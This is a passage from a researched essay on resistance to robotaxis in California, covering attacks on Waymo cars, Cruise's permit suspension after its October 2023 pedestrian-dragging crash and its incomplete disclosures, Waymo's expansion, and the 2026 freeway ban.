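Reports also differ on how the cars got there. Gitlin (2025), in *Protesters summon, burn Waymo robotaxis in Los Angeles after ICE raids*, wrote that protesters had summoned all five. Waymo told CBS News (2025) that it did not believe anyone had targeted its cars, which "happened to be present during the protests". The company would know whether someone had booked them, but it also had a commercial reason to deny being a target. If protesters did summon the cars, they chose them in advance, though they may only have wanted empty vehicles to burn.

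de Guzman and Sutherland (2025), in *Why Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Became a Target of Protesters in Los Angeles*, collected several explanations. One, from The Wall Street Journal, was that protesters wanted to obstruct traffic. This is plausible, since others had already occupied a freeway and a disabled car makes a good barrier.

Some social media users said instead that protesters saw the cars as part of a police surveillance state. The concern has a basis in fact. That April, 404 Media had reported that Los Angeles police obtained a Waymo's footage while investigating a hit-and-run that did not involve the car. Bloomberg had reported in 2023 that police were increasingly seeking video from self-driving cars. Waymo said it reviewed each request to make sure it was lawful. But the slogans reported on the cars were about ICE, and the people talking about cameras were commenting from outside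 the protests.

The Verge argued that the cars represented a change "that a lot of people are unhappy about". Elise Joshi, a climate and labor organizer, wrote that she prayed for Waymo's downfall and that politicians were using the service as an excuse to defund public transit. This is direct opposition to robotaxis, but it again comes from a commentator.

The simplest explanation is that the cars were available. They had no driver to defend them or be hurt, and they could not get away. Fortune (2025) reported that it was unclear whether protesters had singled out the Waymos or the Lime rental scooters also caught up in the unrest, or whether both were just in the wrong place. Availability and obstruction best fit the known facts, though distrust of the cameras or of technology companies may have made the cars more tempting. The only reported evidence from the attackers themselves is graffiti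 about immigration enforcement. Waymo temporarily withdrew from downtown but kept operating elsewhere in Los Angeles.

### Individual and group resistance

Sina Nordhoff argues in *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) that people resist a technology when they perceive it as a threat. Nordhoff's three types of resistance help to separate the cases above: passive, such as delaying; active, such as speaking out or forming coalitions; and aggressive, such as sabotage. Drawing on earlier work on information technology, Nordhoff adds that individual resistance can become group resistance when people come to share perceptions, feelings and ways of responding.

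Safe Street Rebel fits the description of group resistance because its members shared a view of the threat, a tactic and rules for using it. The Chinatown crowd was excited for a few minutes, but nobody has shown that its members had a common opinion about robotaxis. The tire-slashing and SoMa suspects allegedly acted alone, and their acts are hard to call resistance in Nordhoff's sense without knowing what they thought of the cars.

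Nordhoff analyzed 325 public comments on robotaxis in San Francisco, sent to the CPUC between February 2020 and August 2023. A program counted a sentence toward a theme if it contained at least two of the theme's keywords. It counted 76 sentences about dangerous encounters with the cars, 76 about the lack of a driver to make eye contact with, 52 about traffic obstruction, 42 about privacy, 25 about public engagement and 19 about unemployment.

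Illegal driving and AI as a threat to humanity both scored zero as themes, but the keyword method missed comments about each. Nordhoff quotes several people who complained about cars breaking traffic laws, and one commenter who cited scientists' warnings about AI and asked the CPUC to reject the expansion "for the sake of humanity". The zero for AI is therefore weak evidence of how many people saw it as a threat.

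The study does not measure how common resistance was among residents, because the commenters chose to write in. They could also read earlier comments, and Nordhoff had no information about their age or income. The study did not examine people who put traffic cones on cars or damaged them, and its data end before the Chinatown fire. It therefore offers evidence of what worried the critics who wrote to the CPUC, but it cannot explain why anyone attacked a car.

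### The attacks as opposition to AI

Some writers have treated the attacks as a revolt against AI or automation. In *Shirtless Man Starts Butlerian Jihad Against Waymo In East Hollywood*, Gach (2026) named one man's July 2026 attack after the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. The headline was playful, and the known facts do not support the serious claim that the attack was a revolt against AI or automation. KFI AM 640's *Shirtless Man Vandalizes Waymo in East Hollywood* (2026) reported that police had taken the man into custody but had not released further details.

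A case in Denver offers somewhat better evidence of a grievance about automation. Since Waymo began service there in September 2026, a man has repeatedly trapped its cars with cones and thrown eggs at them. His car belongs to a company that leases vehicles to a rival rideshare service, according to Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026). In *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, Tangermann (2026) called the man's motives "hazy" but saw the case as part of a battle over drivers' livelihoods. That may be right, but nobody has identified the man or heard his reasons. The district attorney's office initially saw no crime because there was no damage, but it is now collecting evidence of possible damage.

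Safe Street Rebel's stated reasons were mostly about cars, transit and consent. Manissa Maharawal, who studies protests against the technology industry, told KQED about earlier San Francisco protests in which activists burned rental scooters in front of a Google bus. Those activists objected to companies trying out products on the city with little input from residents. Neither the scooters nor the buses depended on AI. Some people who opposed robotaxis in the CPUC's public comments did object to AI itself, but there is no comparable evidence that the people who attacked the cars did.

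The attacks also can't show whether resistance is growing, because nobody appears to have published a count of attacks on robotaxis per mile or per year. Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* reports that Waymo's cars have driven more than 270 million miles without a driver and add about 4 million a week. The number of attacks could therefore rise even as the rate per mile falls. A count would also be a poor measure of how many people were involved, since police attribute about 30 eggings in Denver to one man and the 20 tire slashings in San Francisco to one suspect.

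## Why Cruise lost its permits while Waymo grew

Eleven weeks after the CPUC's vote, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. Cruise never got them back, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis at the end of 2024. Waymo, which held the same kinds of permit and faced the same opponents, kept its permits and expanded across much of California.

### The fire truck and the pedestrian

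On August 17, 2023, a week after the vote, a Cruise car drove through a green light, failed to yield to a fire truck crossing with its lights and siren on, and collided with it. The DMV responded within a day by having Cruise halve its fleet, to at most 50 driverless cars in the daytime and 150 at night. The state had not limited either company's fleet in response to the fire chief's 55 reports of interference.

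*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) reports that Cruise still planned to launch in Los Angeles and other cities. Koopman, the engineer whose testimony the city had cited, relied mainly on an investigation that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The firm's published report is partly redacted, and Koopman advises readers to presume it resolves ambiguities in Cruise's favor.

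At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light near Fifth and Market Streets. After the light turned green and both accelerated, a woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against the signal. As she passed in front of the Cruise car, it sped up from 5.5 to about 13.5 miles per hour because its software predicted that she would be out of its path in time. Oncoming traffic made her stop in the next lane, where the Nissan hit her at 21.7 miles per hour and its driver fled.

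The impact threw her into the robotaxi's path. Cruise's software had been tracking both her and the Nissan, but it could not predict that the Nissan would hit her, and it lost track of her during the collision. She entered the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her. Koopman calculates that immediate braking would have been just enough to avoid her. The car began braking hard about half a second late, hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, and stopped with her underneath.

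The software then misclassified the impact as a side collision, which triggered a programmed move out of the traffic lane. The car contacted a remote center in Arizona for help but started moving again almost at once, without waiting for an answer. It dragged the woman 20 feet, reaching 7.7 miles per hour, and stopped only because the software detected that a wheel was slipping. Part of her legs had been visible to a side camera throughout. The investigators said a human driver would not be expected to make this mistake. She survived with severe injuries.

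### What Cruise told officials

By 3:45 a.m., at least 100 Cruise employees had read on the company's internal messaging system that the car had dragged her. Later that day, Cruise showed reporters a video that ended before the dragging. It also met with local, state and federal officials but did not bring up the dragging, planning to let the video "speak for itself". Its first two crash reports to the federal road safety agency also omitted the dragging.

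Cruise and the DMV disagree about what the DMV saw at their meeting on October 3. In its order suspending the testing permit, the California DMV (2023) wrote that the footage ended when the car first stopped. The department said it learned about the car's second movement from another government agency, asked for the full video and received it on October 13. Cruise replied that it had shown the complete video at the meeting. Koopman's account supports Cruise, but he adds that some officials may have missed the end because of a poor internet connection. In both versions, Cruise did not mention the dragging. Its staff felt they had "dodged a bullet" when regulators did not ask.

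San Francisco's emergency responders, who analyze crashes regularly, did notice the dragging and asked about it. They had no authority over Cruise's permits.

On October 24, the DMV suspended the deployment permit and the permit for driverless testing, effective immediately. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives four grounds, the first two under the rules for deployment and the others under the rules for testing:

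1. The cars' performance showed that they were not safe for the public's operation.
2. Cruise had misrepresented information about the safety of its technology.
3. An act or omission by Cruise made its testing an unreasonable risk to the public.
4. Cruise was engaging in a practice that required immediate suspension for the safety of people on the road.

According to the DMV's order on the testing permit, Cruise's failure to mention the pull-over maneuver made it harder for the DMV to judge whether the cars were safe. The maneuver also suggested to the DMV that Cruise's other driverless cars might put an injured person at further risk.

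Cruise could keep testing with a safety driver. It could also demand a hearing within 60 days, but its driverless cars had to stay off the road in the meantime. To get the permits back, it had to convince the DMV that it had fixed the problems. At the CPUC, by contrast, Waymo's permit had stayed in force while the city tried to prove that the cars were a hazard.

### Whether local opposition caused the suspension

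The DMV's stated grounds for the suspension offer little evidence that the city's complaints about Cruise, which had gone on for more than a year, led to it. The grounds concern the crash and the missing information, and none of them mentions blocked streets or fire engines. Koopman thinks the DMV was arguably reacting more to feeling duped by Cruise than to the crash itself.

The DMV's treatment of Waymo is stronger evidence that local pressure was not enough to make a company lose its permits. On January 11, 2024, less than three months after suspending Cruise, the department approved Waymo's driverless cars for parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula, even though San Francisco was then challenging Waymo's CPUC permit.

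The comparison is imperfect because the two companies had different records. Most of the incidents the city had documented involved companies other than Waymo, and the fire-truck collision had already put Cruise on what Koopman calls "a sort of probation". Months of complaints may also have made the DMV less patient with Cruise. The DMV did not name the agency that told it about the dragging. If it was a city agency, local officials contributed to the suspension by passing on that information. But there is no sign that the DMV was about to suspend the permits before the crash and Cruise's silence about it.

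Local opposition may have had a much less welcome effect. Koopman conjectures that Cruise had "possibly" programmed its cars to pull over immediately because of heavy criticism from residents and officials for blocking lanes. The published parts of Quinn Emanuel's report explain the design only as a way to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a safe state after something goes wrong, and a company might well clear the lane for that reason alone. Even if Koopman is right, nobody had asked for cars that would move after hitting a person, before anyone had checked where the person was. Cruise could have made the car wait for its remote staff.

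### Cruise's penalties and closure

Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide two days after the suspension. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned on November 19, 2023. In December the company dismissed nine other executives and cut 24 percent of its workforce. The injured woman reportedly received a settlement of between $8 million and $12 million.

Three government bodies also penalized Cruise:

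| Date | Body | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | CPUC | $112,500 | Withholding information about the crash |
| September 30, 2024 | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
| November 14, 2024 | U.S. Attorney for the Northern District of California | $500,000 | Submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation |

Cruise admitted submitting the false report under an agreement that let it avoid trial if it met certain conditions. All three penalties were for what the company told officials or left out, rather than for how its car had driven.

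On December 10, 2024, General Motors announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business, and it expected to save more than $1 billion a year. The fines were far smaller, about $2.1 million in all. The suspension probably mattered much more than the fines, because Cruise lost more than a year in its main market while Waymo was expanding. Even without the crash, General Motors might have given up on such an expensive business.

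### Waymo's expansion

The CPUC's procedure became easier for Waymo after the 2023 vote. When the DMV enlarges the area where its cars may drive, Waymo now only has to update its passenger safety plan in a simpler kind of advice letter, which staff can approve without a vote of the commissioners. The California Public Utilities Commission lists three such expansions in its latest approval:

| Area added | DMV approval | CPUC staff approval |
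|---|---|---|
| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the Peninsula | January 11, 2024 | March 1, 2024 |
| More of the Peninsula, including San José | March 17, 2025 | May 19, 2025 |
| More of Northern and Southern California | November 21, 2025 | August 14, 2026 |

Waymo's ridership has grown with its territory. In November 2025, Waymo told CBS News that it was providing more than 1 million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County. In September 2026, its busiest month in California so far, it gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state, or about 51,000 a day, according to CPUC data reported by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. The same data show that its cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. This partly supports Safe Street Rebel's prediction that robotaxis would add to traffic, although taxi and rideshare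 drivers also travel empty between fares.

Waymo has also expanded well beyond California. It launched publicly in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). A California State Assembly paper describes Waymo as the only company with a deployment permit in the state, so local opposition once directed at both Cruise and Waymo now has only Waymo as a target.

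### Waymo's safety record

According to Waymo's own figures, which Potter reports, its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The insurers' institute also reports a reduction, of 68 percent, for a broader set of crashes.

The evidence on deaths is still thin. The United States has roughly 1.3 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven, so three or four would be expected over Waymo's 270 million driverless miles. One fatal crash more or less would change the comparison considerably. Injury crashes are common enough to allow a much firmer estimate.

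The averages may also be of little use for judging freeway driving. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025 and suspended them for part of 2026, so most of its driverless miles were probably on city streets.

### Public opinion in San Francisco

San Francisco voters appear to have become much more favorable to robotaxis. Polls by GrowSF, a local political group founded by technology workers, found that fewer than half of voters supported them in September 2023 and about two-thirds did in July 2025. These results call for some caution because GrowSF generally supports the technology industry. A larger problem is that the second poll came before the December 2025 blackout and the July 4 gridlock, so it doesn't measure how voters feel now.

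Opposition continued. In October 2025 a Waymo ran over KitKat, a popular neighborhood cat, and San Francisco supervisor Jackie Fielder called on the state to let local voters decide on driverless cars. The DMV approved Waymo's largest expansion the following month.

When the CPUC reviewed that expansion in 2026, 29 organizations and individuals wrote in support, including the California Bicycle Coalition and the Silicon Valley Bicycle Coalition, although cyclists had started the coning campaign. Many of the letters mentioned Waymo's community engagement, so they may reflect the company's outreach as much as public opinion.

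### The freeway order of November 2026

The agency that had suspended Cruise also imposed the freeway ban, Waymo's worst regulatory setback in California. On May 18, 2026, Waymo cars drove into active freeway construction zones. Waymo paused its freeway rides that month and in June filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen such incursions. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reports that the rides were starting again by July 29.

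A DMV spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026) that the incursions had recurred despite the restrictions and corrective measures that followed the May incidents. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that the Highway 101 incursion and the highway patrol encounter that led to the ban happened on November 5 and 6. In the second incident, an officer had to swerve in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

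The order became public on November 17, six days after it took effect. In KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026), Waymo attributed the stoppage to "recent freeway construction zone encounters". It said the Highway 101 incident had caused no collisions or injuries and called the episodes "largely isolated".

The DMV treated Cruise much more harshly than Waymo. After one severe injury, it took all of Cruise's driverless cars off the road and accused the company of misrepresentation. It barred Waymo's driverless cars only from freeways, and did so before anyone was hurt. The restriction covers Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo can still carry passengers on city streets, where San Francisco's complaints began, and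 can test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel.

The DMV based this order on new incidents on state freeways, one involving the state highway patrol. San Francisco's campaign does not appear to have prompted it either.

The ban was still in place on November 25, when *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* (Kenney, 2026) covered it. The DMV has not said how long the ban might last.
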